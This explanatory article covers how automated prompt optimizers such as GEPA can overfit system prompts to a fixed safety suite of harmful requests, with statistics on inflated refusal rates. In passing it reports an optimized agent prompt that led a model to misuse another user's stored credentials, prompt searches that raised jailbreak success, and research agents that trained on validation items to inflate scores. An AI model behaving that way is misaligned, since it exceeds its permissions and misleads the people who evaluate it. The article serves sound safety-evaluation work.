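# Overfitting of optimized prompts to a fixed safety test suite

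## How a prompt search uses a safety suite

Overfitting to a safety test suite can happen when a program repeatedly rewrites a language model's instructions, scores each version on the same list of harmful requests, and keeps the best-scoring one. With those instructions, the model may refuse nearly everything on the list but refuse less reliably when someone rewords the requests, presents them in an unfamiliar style, or gives them as tasks to an agent that can use tools. In that case, the score overstates the model's safety.

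The instructions are usually a system prompt, which is text that the developer writes and the software places before each user's message. It might set a role, a tone, or rules about what to decline. In an experiment in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the system prompt comes immediately before a harmful request from HarmBench, a public collection of such requests, and a separate classifier model scores the result. A short text in that position can change a model's behaviour. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that adding one safety-oriented system prompt improved safety on all three tested models.

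Writing these prompts by hand takes a lot of trial and error. An optimizer is a program, usually driven by a language model, that automates this work by proposing new prompts and keeping those that score better. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a software-engineering assistant, defines prompt optimization as automatically rewriting prompts to maximize a task score, without the weight gradients used in ordinary training. One widely known optimizer is GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues presented in *GEPA* (2025). GEPA's website lists Shopify, Databricks and Dropbox as users, and its quick-start example optimizes a system prompt.

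### Why harmful requests enter the score

An optimizer improves what its score measures, and a score for ordinary work may not measure refusal. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) started from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and ran an optimizer for 50 steps on harmful requests from HarmBench. They tracked the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer, on other HarmBench requests. With correctness as the score, the rate rose from 0.08 to a peak of 0.27. With helpfulness as the score, it started at 0.07 and never went above 0.05 afterwards. Zhao and colleagues favour the explanation that the helpfulness score also partly measured harmlessness, which a developer would be unlikely to guess from its name. The training requests were all harmful, so the size of the rise does not predict the effect of a search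 on ordinary tasks.

A more ordinary search can also go wrong, and less visibly. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) ran GEPA three times on the instructions of an agent whose notes held login credentials, and scored only task success. All three final versions kept the credential rules word for word, but two had gained a line elsewhere that told the agent to log in with the stored credentials. Under a weaker model, these two misused another user's credentials in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, against 0 of 80 for the starting instructions. Under the model used in the search, there was no misuse, so running harmful tasks on that model during the search would probably have missed the problem. Including safety in the score is a sensible precaution, but it can catch only the failures that the test items trigger in the model being tested.

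The precaution is a safety suite, a fixed list of harmful requests used to measure each candidate prompt's refusal rate. The score must also include the ordinary tasks, because otherwise the optimizer could reach 100% with a prompt that makes the model refuse everything. There is some reason to expect a drift in that direction. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones from its general willingness to refuse, and reports that the type and clarity of the system prompt had larger and more consistent effects on the willingness to refuse. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, the prompt that improved safety everywhere had mixed effects on harmless requests, depending on the model. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*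 (2025) includes both answers to harmless tasks and refusals of harmful ones in its objective, although its optimizer rewrites the user's request, not the system prompt.

### One turn of the loop

In a hypothetical example, a company wants a better system prompt for its customer-support assistant. The company has 300 ordinary support tasks and a safety suite of 200 harmful requests. The search starts from a seed prompt, with which the model refuses 190 of the 200 harmful requests, or 95%.

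GEPA takes its data in two sets. It passes whole items from the feedback set to a language model that writes new prompts, but only records scores on the selection set. The search first scores the seed prompt on the selection set, and then each turn goes as follows.

1. **Choose a parent.** GEPA keeps a pool of prompts with a separate score for each item. It draws the next parent at random from the prompts that hold the top score on at least one item, after removing any that another prompt beats outright, and favours those that lead on many items. A prompt with a middling average thus stays in play if it secures a refusal that the other prompts miss.
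2. **Run a small batch.** The model works through a few items from the feedback set with the parent prompt in place. Agrawal and colleagues used three at a time. In the example these might be two support tasks and one harmful request.
3. **Score the replies.** A harmful request earns 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. The evaluator can attach a comment, for instance on why a reply was harmful.
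4. **Feed back and propose.** The prompt-writing model receives the current prompt, the items, the replies, the scores and the comments, and writes a revised prompt.
5. **Keep or reject.** The revised prompt runs on the same small batch. If it beats its parent, GEPA scores it on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool. If not, GEPA drops it.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set. Promotion is the decision to replace the current prompt with the returned one. A developer can make this decision or let an agent make it.

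Several small choices in this loop, including how to score refusals, determine how closely the search can follow the suite. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, counts a reply as a refusal if it opens with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". This check takes little compute, but it would also count a reply that opens with a stock apology and then helps anyway. A classifier applied to the whole reply avoids this mistake but makes others.

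The comments matter more because the prompt-writing model receives them verbatim, according to *GEPA in depth*, the guide to GEPA in the DSPy programming library. If the evaluator returns no comment, DSPy substitutes a single line with the score. By default, DSPy also removes items with a perfect score from the batch before the rewriting step. In the running example, the 190 requests that the seed prompt already handles would therefore contribute little text at first, and the ten failures would supply most of the safety feedback. The prompt-writing model can include details of those ten requests in the new prompt.

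The search also depends on how much each refusal counts. If all 500 items count equally, eight more refusals raise the average by 1.6 points, the same as eight more solved support tasks. A developer can also score safety separately. GEPA's *Candidate Selection Strategies* explains how to keep a second score and let it influence the choice of parents. DSPy still picks the prompt with the highest aggregate score as the final winner, so refusals affect that choice only if the aggregate includes them. Promotion rules can be stricter. Among the rules that So and colleagues compared, the loosest accepts any version that solves more tasks in a batch than its parent, another requires a statistically significant gain, and a third adds a veto if the new version causes harm where the old one did not.

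Finally, one list may serve as both the training and validation sets. DSPy's suggested split is 20% of the examples for training and 80% for validation, which would divide the suite into 40 requests for feedback and 160 for selection. But if the developer supplies only one list, DSPy uses it for both. Agrawal and colleagues describe doing this when they wanted GEPA to "overfit" a set of programming tasks, which made sense because those tasks were the entire job. An assistant, however, must also refuse harmful requests outside the suite's 200. Even a proper split doesn't fully remove the problem, because all surviving candidates are scored on the same selection requests, and the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

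### The reuse gap and the shift gap

Suppose the search ends with a prompt that makes the model refuse 198 of the 200 requests, or 99%. To check whether that rate holds beyond the suite, the company needs harmful requests that were not used in the search. It can draw new ones from the same source as the suite, or it can collect requests of a changed kind, such as rewordings, new attack styles or agent tasks.

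The reuse gap is the refusal rate on the suite minus the refusal rate on fresh requests from the same source. The shift gap is the refusal rate on those fresh requests minus the refusal rate on requests of a changed kind. Both names are working labels and not standard terms. With *R* for the refusal rate, the middle term cancels when one adds them:

$$(R_{\text{suite}} - R_{\text{fresh}}) + (R_{\text{fresh}} - R_{\text{changed}}) = R_{\text{suite}} - R_{\text{changed}}$$

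The difference between the suite score and the refusal rate on changed requests is therefore the sum of the two gaps, so a developer who measures only that difference cannot tell how much of it comes from reusing the suite.

Agrawal and colleagues use "generalization gap" for the difference between validation and test performance, which is close to the reuse gap when both sets come from one source. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for the difference between performance on training data and on data from a different distribution, which combines the reuse and shift gaps. It also points out that an optimized prompt may still perform well on unseen items from the original source but do worse on harder or shifted ones. A small reuse gap is therefore weak evidence about the shift gap.

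### Comparing gains against the seed prompt

A low refusal rate on new requests does not by itself show overfitting. The new requests may simply be harder, and the seed prompt, which nobody optimized, may fail on them as well. The useful comparison sets the gain over the seed on the suite against the gain over the seed on new requests. All the figures here are invented:

| | Suite | Fresh, same source | Changed kind |
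|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Optimized prompt | 99% | 97% | 81% |
| Gain over the seed | +4 | +2 | +1 |

The optimized prompt scores 18 points lower on the changed requests than on the suite, but the seed prompt already scored 15 points lower. Optimization therefore accounts for 18 − 15 = 3 points of the drop, which equals the gain on the suite minus the gain on the changed requests, 4 − 1 = 3. With the middle column, these 3 points can be split into 2 from the reuse gap, which grew from 0 to 2, and 1 from the shift gap, which grew from 15 to 16.

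Fu and colleagues define a prompt as overfitted when optimization lowers the error on the training items while the gap to the target data widens. The optimized prompt fits this definition because its error on the suite fell from 5% to 1% and the gap widened from 15 points to 18. It still does slightly better than the seed on changed requests, 81% against 80%, so the company has no reason here to go back to the seed. But the company would be wrong to expect 99% in use, or even the 4-point improvement measured on the suite.

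The subtraction has weaknesses. A general improvement might help less on harder requests, so some of the excess on changed requests may have nothing to do with memorizing the suite. This affects the fresh column less, because a general improvement should show up there at about its full size. Chance also matters, since with 200 changed requests, a gain of one percentage point is two requests. And if somebody tuned the seed prompt by hand against the same suite, it has its own reuse gap, which the comparison would hide.

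Percentage points can also make the result look better than it is when the seed prompt already scores close to 100%. Here the seed could gain at most 5 points on the suite. The optimized prompt removed eight of the ten failures on the suite, or 80%, but it cut failures on changed requests only from 20% to 19%, a reduction of one twentieth. It helps to look at both the change in percentage points and the share of failures removed.

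Real searches have shown such excesses on question answering and mathematics, though not on refusals. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) compared optimized prompts with their seeds, both on the items that guided selection and on held-out items from the same datasets. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, GEPA gained 1.3 points on the selection items of a question-answering benchmark and lost 0.8 on the held-out items, an excess of 2.1, though the held-out loss was not statistically significant. On mathematics, SkillOpt, which edits a file of instructions, gained 6.0 points on the selection problems but only 0.4 on held-out problems. GEPA also gained 6.0 points on the selection problems, but most of its gain carried over, with about 4.4 points on held-out problems.

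Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks, none of which is a list of harmful requests. The closest is PUPA, whose score combines the quality of a reply with a penalty for leaking personal information to an untrusted model. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 78.57 to 94.47 on 221 PUPA test items that were not used in the search.

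## How repeated scoring inflates the refusal rate

In the running example, the optimized prompt made the model refuse 99% of the suite but only 97% of fresh requests from the same source. A reuse gap of this size can appear even if the prompt contains nothing taken from the suite. A score on 200 requests depends partly on chance, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring prompts tends to select ones whose scores were raised by chance.

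*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a self-improving system accepts changes that do not help. Picking the best of several candidates favours whichever one was luckiest on the test items. Testing over many rounds makes a false success more likely. Adaptive dependence arises when earlier scores on the same items shape later candidates. The first two would cause errors even if the developer drew a fresh suite for every round, but adaptive dependence comes from reusing the same one.

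### The best of fifty candidates

Suppose a search produces fifty candidates, and with each of them the model would refuse exactly 95% of all requests from the suite's source. None of them is better than the seed. On 200 requests, a candidate shows ten failures on average, but the number varies, and a single candidate has a 2.6% chance of showing at most four. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the fifty shows at most four failures is

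$$1 - (1 - 0.0264)^{50} \approx 0.74$$

In about three searches out of four, then, the developer would see a prompt that scores 98% or more, although the true improvement is zero. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives:

| Candidates | Chance that the best scores 98% or more | Average score of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 24% | 97.2% |
| 50 | 74% | 98.1% |
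| 200 | 99.5% | 98.6% |

Most of the inflation comes early. Ten candidates already add 2.2 points, while going from 50 to 200 adds only half a point.

Real candidates tend to fail on the same requests, because they all face the same 200 and usually share much of their text. This overlap reduces the inflation. Suppose every candidate fails on the same five requests and on another five at random. The best of fifty would then score 97.1% on average, instead of the 98.1% expected with independent errors, and could never reach 98%, because five failures are certain.

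Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this inflation the winner's curse in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They looked for it in real prompt searches, using random search and DSPy with eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. This gap overstates the curse, because the reference is a nearly equally weighted average of the shortlisted prompts' scores, and the winner may really be better than the average shortlisted prompt.

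Another comparison in their results comes closer to the reuse gap. Zhang and colleagues also picked the winner on half of the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged over ten such splits. The ordinary best-of score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average in all four combinations of subject and search method. That difference may slightly overstate the reuse gap, since a choice based on half the questions is a little worse. But they wrote the prompts with one set of questions and compared them on another, so the figures contain no adaptive dependence. A safety suite that also supplies feedback to the optimizer could produce a larger gap.

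### Testing over many rounds

Statisticians have long had corrections for repeated testing. To compare two prompts on the same suite, a developer can look only at the requests on which the outcomes differ. If the prompts are equally good, each of these differences is equally likely to favor either one. Suppose the model refuses eight requests under the optimized prompt that it did not refuse under the seed prompt, and there are no differences in the other direction. The chance that all eight would favor the optimized prompt is (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%, well below the usual 5% threshold.

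But with fifty such tests of useless candidates, the chance of at least one false success could be as high as 92%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.1% for each. Eight wins out of eight are then no longer enough, and the candidate would have to fix all ten of the seed's failures and introduce no new ones, for a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.098%. With 52 or more tests, even a perfect score on the suite would not pass. A suite of 200 requests is very small for this purpose when the seed already refuses 95% of them, because a candidate can improve on only ten.

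Sun and colleagues showed this problem in an experiment on a different kind of task. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies forest types from tabular data. One rule accepted the change with the largest gain on a fixed set of 2,000 items. Over 30 runs, it accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no improvement on held-out data. The fixed set overstated the final gain by 0.43 points, or by 0.15 points when it held 10,000 items. Still, the true gain was about 7 points, so most of the measured progress was real. If the overstatement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, a set of 200 would have overstated the gain by about 1.4 points.

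The Bonferroni-corrected test made no false promotions at either size. But on 2,000 items it accepted only 1.3 changes per run, and the true gain fell to 2.35 points. On 10,000 items it accepted 6.5 changes per run, and the true gain fell only slightly.

### Why corrections miss adaptive dependence

In a search loop, the suite's requests influence which candidates get tested. After the seed prompt fails on ten requests, the optimizer can write a new prompt in response to those ten, and that prompt is then tested on the same ten. This violates the assumption behind a correction for fifty tests that the developer would have tested the same fifty candidates whatever requests the suite contained.

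Suppose the new prompt adds ten narrow prohibitions, each of which fits one failed request and almost nothing else. The score on the suite rises from 95% to 100%, while the refusal rate on fresh requests stays close to 95%. With only one candidate and one test, no correction for multiple comparisons is needed, and ten improvements out of ten would be significant even at a threshold of 0.1%. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that each outcome was as random as a coin toss, and the optimizer wrote the prohibitions to fix those ten requests.

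Adaptive dependence can arise even if the optimizer receives only scores. Suppose it tries twenty extra sentences one at a time, none of which changes the true refusal rate, and then combines those that happened to raise the score. Testing the combined prompt brings the developer's count to 21 tests. But twenty results, each up or down, could have led to more than a million different combinations, and the suite's scores determined which one the optimizer wrote. A correction has to account for all of these combinations, including those the optimizer never tried. Sun and colleagues' REUSE procedure does this by counting the possible histories of promotion decisions.

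In their experiment, the Bonferroni correction worked without this extra allowance, despite lacking a guarantee. But the language model that proposed the changes got its feedback from a separate development set. An optimizer that is shown its failures on the test suite has far more opportunity to fit it.

### Counting the prompts that the search could have written

There is a bound on the inflation that remains valid under adaptive dependence. Take a prompt that somebody fixed before drawing the suite of *n* requests. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the probability that its suite score differs from its true refusal rate by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2*n*ε²). For *M* possible prompts fixed in advance, the probability that any of them differs by more than ε is at most *M* times as large. Setting this total equal to δ and solving for ε gives

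$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt on the list has a suite score within ε of its true refusal rate. This guarantee covers the prompt the search returns, however the search uses the scores, as long as that prompt is on the list.

With *n* = 200 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 9.6 points for one prompt and about 16 points for a thousand. It grows slowly with the number of prompts because it depends on that number only through its logarithm. But an optimizer writes free text, so the list must contain every prompt it might write. For a list of all prompts of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, ε is about 95 points, which rules out almost nothing. Reducing ε to 3 points would take about 200,000 requests.

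These are worst-case figures. The bound is loose because it adds up the error probabilities as if no two prompts ever failed together, and because it doesn't account for rates near 100% varying less than rates near 50%. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives a tighter version for outcomes such as pass and fail. At a rate of 95%, it shrinks the margin to a little under half its size, which is still very wide for a 32-token prompt.

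### Priors from a language model

The count also treats every string of 32 tokens alike, including gibberish that no optimizer would write. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by using a prior, which is a probability distribution over prompts that the developer fixes before looking at the test items. A language model can supply one, since it assigns a probability to any text. For a chosen prompt *p* with prior probability *P*(*p*), a common form of the bound limits the amount by which the true failure rate exceeds the measured one to

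$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(p)} + \ln\frac{n}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

If the prior spreads its probability evenly over *M* prompts, the first term is ln *M*, and the result is close to the earlier bound. If the prior instead gives more probability to plausible text, the first term is much smaller for a short, natural prompt than for a long or odd one.

Akinwande and colleagues had used such priors to get bounds within a few points of the true error, but on image tasks with thousands of examples. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried the idea with 150 to 300 examples, about the size of a safety suite. The task was to label online comments as hate speech or not. They ran an automatic prompt optimizer for 200 steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash to minimize the bound instead of the error. The prior was the language model's probability for a prompt, given a short introduction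 that mentioned hate speech classification.

The search selected "Is this hate speech?", with an upper bound of 46.8% on its error at 90% confidence. The bound is about four times the test error of 11.2%, so it has little practical use, but it is at least below 50%. Optimizing for accuracy alone under the same prior produced a 30-word question and a bound above 100%. The longer question's error rose from 8.7% on the training examples to 14.1% on the test examples, while the shorter question's error fell from 13.1% to 11.2%. Overfitting of the longer question would produce this pattern, but the confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap.

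The guarantee weakens quickly as prompts get longer. With the same probabilities, 200 requests and δ = 0.05, the formula above gives a margin of about 25 points for the short question and 48 points for the 30-word one. A 300-word system prompt with the same negative log-probability per word would have a margin of about 145 points. If that per-word value were a third as large, the margin would still be about 85 points.

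A developer could get a tighter bound by using a prior built around the seed prompt, so that the bound's penalty depends only on the edits. A search that changes two sentences of a long prompt might then still have a meaningful guarantee with a suite of a few thousand requests. Bertran and colleagues call it an open question how to construct such a prior for the strategy prompts in their own experiments.

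### Benchmarks that survived heavy reuse

None of these bounds predicts how much overfitting occurs. Machine learning researchers have tuned their systems on the same public test sets for years, and the resulting overfitting has been much smaller than the worst case.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They followed the original collection and labelling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. The pattern across models does not fit severe overfitting, which should have caused the largest drops in later models because they had gone through more tuning on the old test sets. The ranking of models stayed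 almost the same, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images.

Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. Most of the apparent reuse gap was therefore a shift gap. Researchers could also confuse the two when testing harmful requests, because a second batch written to the same instructions may still be harder to refuse. A comparison with the seed prompt would help reveal this difference in difficulty.

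Competitions on the website Kaggle provide a cleaner test. Kaggle randomly splits the test items into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least a thousand submissions each and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the top entries in competitions scored by accuracy, the effect was typically below 1 percentage point. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

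The exceptions matter here because some resemble a prompt search. Several of the outliers in Roelofs and colleagues' analysis had very small test sets, including one with 400 public items and another with 209. Small sets also produce large differences by chance, so these cases do not prove that the contestants overfitted. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition on detecting the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score. That team ranked first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one.

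Kaggle also limits what contestants can learn by restricting how often they can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores (*The Ladder*, 2015). A prompt optimizer run on a company's own suite usually has no such limits. Even these limits may not be enough on a small suite, since *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports severe overfitting with few items even under the Ladder, a procedure that restricts how scores are released.

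### Recipes that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues propose that benchmarks are resilient because successful strategies in machine learning tend to be short combinations of familiar choices, with little room for details of the test items. To test this, they set up agents that do machine-learning research, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus.

An explorer agent repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set. Each time the explorer reached a new best score, a second agent compressed its strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent then tried to rebuild the model from that prompt and the training data, without seeing the validation set or the explorer's code or record of attempts. Anything the explorer had learned from the validation set could therefore reach the new model only through the prompt.

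The eight datasets covered census and gene-expression tables, the sentiment of film reviews, two image classification tasks, image generation, language modelling, and a reward model trained on human preferences between replies. With a 32-token prompt, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. With an empty prompt, it reached only about the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompts did contribute to its results. The explorer's validation and held-out scores also stayed close on all eight datasets.

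In a second experiment, the explorer received one bit after each attempt instead of a score, indicating whether the new model had beaten the previous best. On every dataset, it did as well as before or slightly better on held-out data. One bit per attempt also keeps the number of possible histories small enough for a useful bound. With at most 50 attempts and 7 improvements, the tighter bound gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. Bertran and colleagues observed gaps of 0.0 to 1.9 points on those tasks.

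They then tried to make the agents overfit by telling them to maximize the validation score at all costs and giving them direct access to the validation items. For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 items, or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, usually because the agents had trained their models on the validation items. Because these changes were made together, the experiment does not show the effect of the instruction alone. None of the 38 inflated results survived compression into a 128-token prompt. This compression check also raised a false alarm at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

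### Long prompts and small suites

The explanation applies only partly to searching for safety prompts. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, the short text describes a training recipe, and the model then learns from a large training set that contains no validation items. A system prompt is the finished product, so the optimizer can write details of the test suite directly into it, and a few hundred words have ample room for ten narrow prohibitions.

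The suite is also much smaller than the validation sets in their main experiments, which had 5,000 to 50,000 items, apart from language modelling, which they measured in tokens. Under the one-bit rule, the simple form of their bound gives a margin for the seventh improvement of 4.7 points on 5,000 items and about 23 points on 200. Even the tighter form, applied to a prompt with 198 refusals out of 200, guarantees a true refusal rate of only about 86%, well below the 95% that the seed scored on the suite. One-bit feedback might still prevent overfitting in practice, but 200 items are too few to confirm that it had.

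Bertran and colleagues' literature review mentions three other explanations for the resilience of benchmarks. The first is that competing models make similar predictions, so a thousand submissions cause only as much overfitting as a much smaller number of independent ones. This probably helps in prompt search too, since candidates often descend from the same seed. The second is that a task with many possible labels is harder to overfit. Refusal has only two outcomes, so it lacks that protection. The third is that analysts adapt to earlier results in limited ways, such as with a bias towards recent results, and so overfit less than a deliberate adversary could. It is unclear how far this applies to an optimizer.

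The information the optimizer receives probably matters most. A search that receives only scores and compares a few dozen similar candidates resembles a Kaggle competition or the ordinary condition in Bertran and colleagues' study, so a reuse gap of a point or two would be unsurprising. But GEPA also passes on the text of the feedback requests, which may be the same requests used to select among candidates. This is closer to the condition in which the agents overfitted, although writing about a test item in a prompt exploits it less than training a model on it does.

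A developer could adapt the compression test to check whether an optimized prompt's gain comes from general instructions or from fitting particular requests in the suite. One model would summarize the optimized prompt in 32 or 64 tokens, and another would write a new system prompt from the summary and the seed, without seeing the suite. If the new prompt kept most of the gain on the suite, the gain probably came from general instructions. If the gain disappeared, the optimized prompt might have fitted particular requests, but the summary might also have dropped detailed rules that are useful everywhere. The developer would then have to test the optimized prompt on fresh requests from the same source to tell which had happened.

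## How the prompt's text comes to fit the test items

An optimizer that receives the text of failed requests can raise the suite score by writing instructions about those requests. The finished prompt often shows signs of this, such as copied or paraphrased test items, a separate rule for each failure, a list of forbidden words, or a length many times that of the seed prompt. These signs do not prove overfitting, because a detailed rule may address a common problem. A prompt can also overfit without showing any of them.

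### A safety clause before and after the search

Suppose the seed prompt in the running example contains this invented sentence:

> Decline requests that would help someone harm, deceive or spy on another person.

With this prompt, the model still complies with ten of the suite's 200 requests. Among them are requests for a letter in a bank's name, a fake doctor's note and a way to track a former partner's phone. After a few rounds of feedback, the clause might read:

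> Decline requests that would help someone harm, deceive or spy on another person. Never write a letter that claims to come from a bank. Never write a doctor's note. Never explain how to track a former partner's phone. Refuse any message that contains "forge", "untraceable" or "without her knowing".

The first three additions each fit one failure, and the word list comes from phrases in the others. Outside the suite, the additions cover much less:

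| Request | Does an added rule apply? |
|---|---|
| A letter in the name of a different bank | Yes |
| A letter in the name of a tax office | No, the rule names only banks |
| A fake reference from a landlord | No |
| Secretly reading a former partner's email | No, the rule names only phone tracking |
| Tracking an employee who "must not notice" | No, neither the topic nor the phrase is on the list |
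| A history question about how Romans used to forge coins | Yes, although the request is harmless |

For the four requests without a matching rule, the model has only the original sentence, as it did under the seed prompt. It would probably refuse such requests about as often as before while the suite score rises, so the main harm is a misleading score. The result could be worse if the optimizer deletes the general sentence to make room for the list, or if the model treats the list as complete. It could also be better, because a language model matches text less rigidly than a search function and may extend the bank rule to the tax office.

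A more general edit could fix the same three failures: "Decline to write documents in the name of a person or institution that has not agreed to it, and decline to help anyone monitor another adult in secret." This is shorter than the four added sentences and covers all four missed requests. It also covers some harmless requests, such as one for a parody letter from a king, so the developer would have to check its effect on ordinary tasks.

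Little in the search favors a general rule over narrow ones. If a small batch contains one failed request, a rule about that request fixes the batch as well as a broader rule does. On the full suite, the broader rule scores higher only until the optimizer has written enough narrow ones. Ten narrow rules that fix ten failures reach the same 100% as one general rule, and the score does not usually penalize prompt length.

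### Traces of failed items in real prompts

*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the successive prompts from several searches, so readers can follow this process on ordinary tasks. Its optimizer, BudgetAPO, scores all candidates in a run on the same small sample of validation items, usually 10 to 25. At each step, it shows the prompt-writing model the first three items in the sample that the current prompt fails. The order never changes, so an item near the top that successive prompts keep failing can be shown repeatedly.

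One run used HotpotQA, a set of questions about short passages where extra words in an answer lower the score. The first accepted rewrite added an instruction not to begin with "Answer:". The second banned repeating the answer, illustrated the mistake with a specific date, and banned a particular markup tag. The third added instructions for dates and for questions without an answer. By then the prompt had grown from 5 words to 220. The date and the tag probably came from replies to failed items, but such details do little harm if the rule they illustrate is general. Most of the gain carried over, with the score rising from 46.9% to 71.4% on the sample and from 50.6% to 68.9% on test items.

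A run on CollIE, where the model must write text that meets exact constraints, went less well. The final prompt had 417 words and included examples with particular words in the fourth, eighth and eleventh positions of a sentence. It raised the score by 26.1 points on the sample but by only 9.0 on test items. The examples may have contributed to this difference, but so may chance, since the sample had only about two dozen items.

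Liu and colleagues found only a weak relation between a prompt's search score and its score on new items. For each of 35 combinations of model and benchmark, they took 9 to 13 prompts from one search and scored them on 40 test items. The median rank correlation was 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In 13 of the 34 combinations with a defined correlation, it was zero or negative. These figures probably understate the value of the search score, because most of the prompts were among the highest-scoring in their run and 40 test items give a noisy ranking. The prompt the search returned still beat the average of the compared prompts by a median of 1.7 points.

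A small sample can easily rank two prompts wrongly even without any fitting. If one prompt succeeds on 80% of all items and another on 88%, and their errors are independent, then on a sample of 24 items they will tie about 12% of the time and the worse prompt will score higher about 17% of the time.

### TextReg's account of narrow rules

When optimization lowers the training error but widens the gap to the target data, Fu and colleagues call the failure *prompt distributional overfitting*. They attribute it to prompts that become longer while their rules become narrower. They give each rule a scope between 0 and 1, which is its average relevance across the inputs that the prompt should handle. In a counting task, "list each item before counting" has a high scope, while a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables has a low one. With |*p*| for the number of tokens and *s̄*(*p*) for the average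 scope of the rules, they define a prompt's *representational inefficiency* as

$$I(p) = |p| \cdot (1 - \bar{s}(p))$$

A 300-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 30, and one of the same length with an average scope of 0.2 has an inefficiency of 240. The formula needs some care with safety rules, because nearly every safety rule is irrelevant to most of what customers ask a support assistant and would look narrow if a developer measured scope over all messages. Measuring scope over harmful requests makes more sense, but a rule against a rare but very serious harm would still score badly, although the developer should keep it.

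TextReg, their method, does not calculate this quantity. It measures length directly and asks a language model to judge whether the rules have become narrower. Each round has three stages:

1. **Filter the feedback.** A language model sorts each suggested correction into one of three groups: general rules, patches for a single case, and matters of style. TextReg keeps only the general rules and removes names, numbers and other details from them. It also maintains a list of earlier rules, called the RuleBank, and gives more support to a correction that keeps coming back.
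2. **Inspect the last edit.** TextReg compares the current prompt with the previous one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, it requests a shorter version. If the language model judges that the rules have become narrower, it requests broader wording or the removal of patches.
3. **Rewrite the prompt.** The prompt-writing model receives both the correction and any advice on length or scope. If the two conflict and no wording satisfies both, the correction takes priority.

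The filter would probably discard the invented clause about bank letters or turn it into a rule about impersonation. If it discarded the clause, the suite score might stay lower for a while, because the model would still fail on that request.

### What TextReg achieved

Fu and colleagues optimized prompts on easier puzzles and tested them on harder ones of the same kind, for instance optimizing on puzzles with three objects and testing on puzzles with five or seven. They also optimized on one set of arithmetic problems and tested on two others. Each search had 12 steps with three training items per step. They used GPT-4o to write the prompts and tested them on four small open-weight models. They mainly compared their method with TextGrad, a well-known optimizer that also revises prompts using written criticism.

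TextReg's largest advantage over TextGrad was 11.8 points, on logic puzzles with five objects, where Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini solved 57.9% with TextReg's prompts and 46.1% with TextGrad's. But the model solved 57.0% with a fixed, unoptimized instruction to think step by step, so nearly all of this advantage came from TextGrad lowering the score. In other tests, TextReg improved more on the fixed instruction. On puzzles about five shuffled objects, Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.8% with the fixed instruction, 69.7% with TextGrad and 79.7% with TextReg.

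Fu and colleagues also followed prompt length during the search. These figures are averages over the seven-object puzzles and two of the test models:

| Optimizer | Tokens at start | Tokens after 12 steps | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 41 | 351 | 42.0% | 39.8% |
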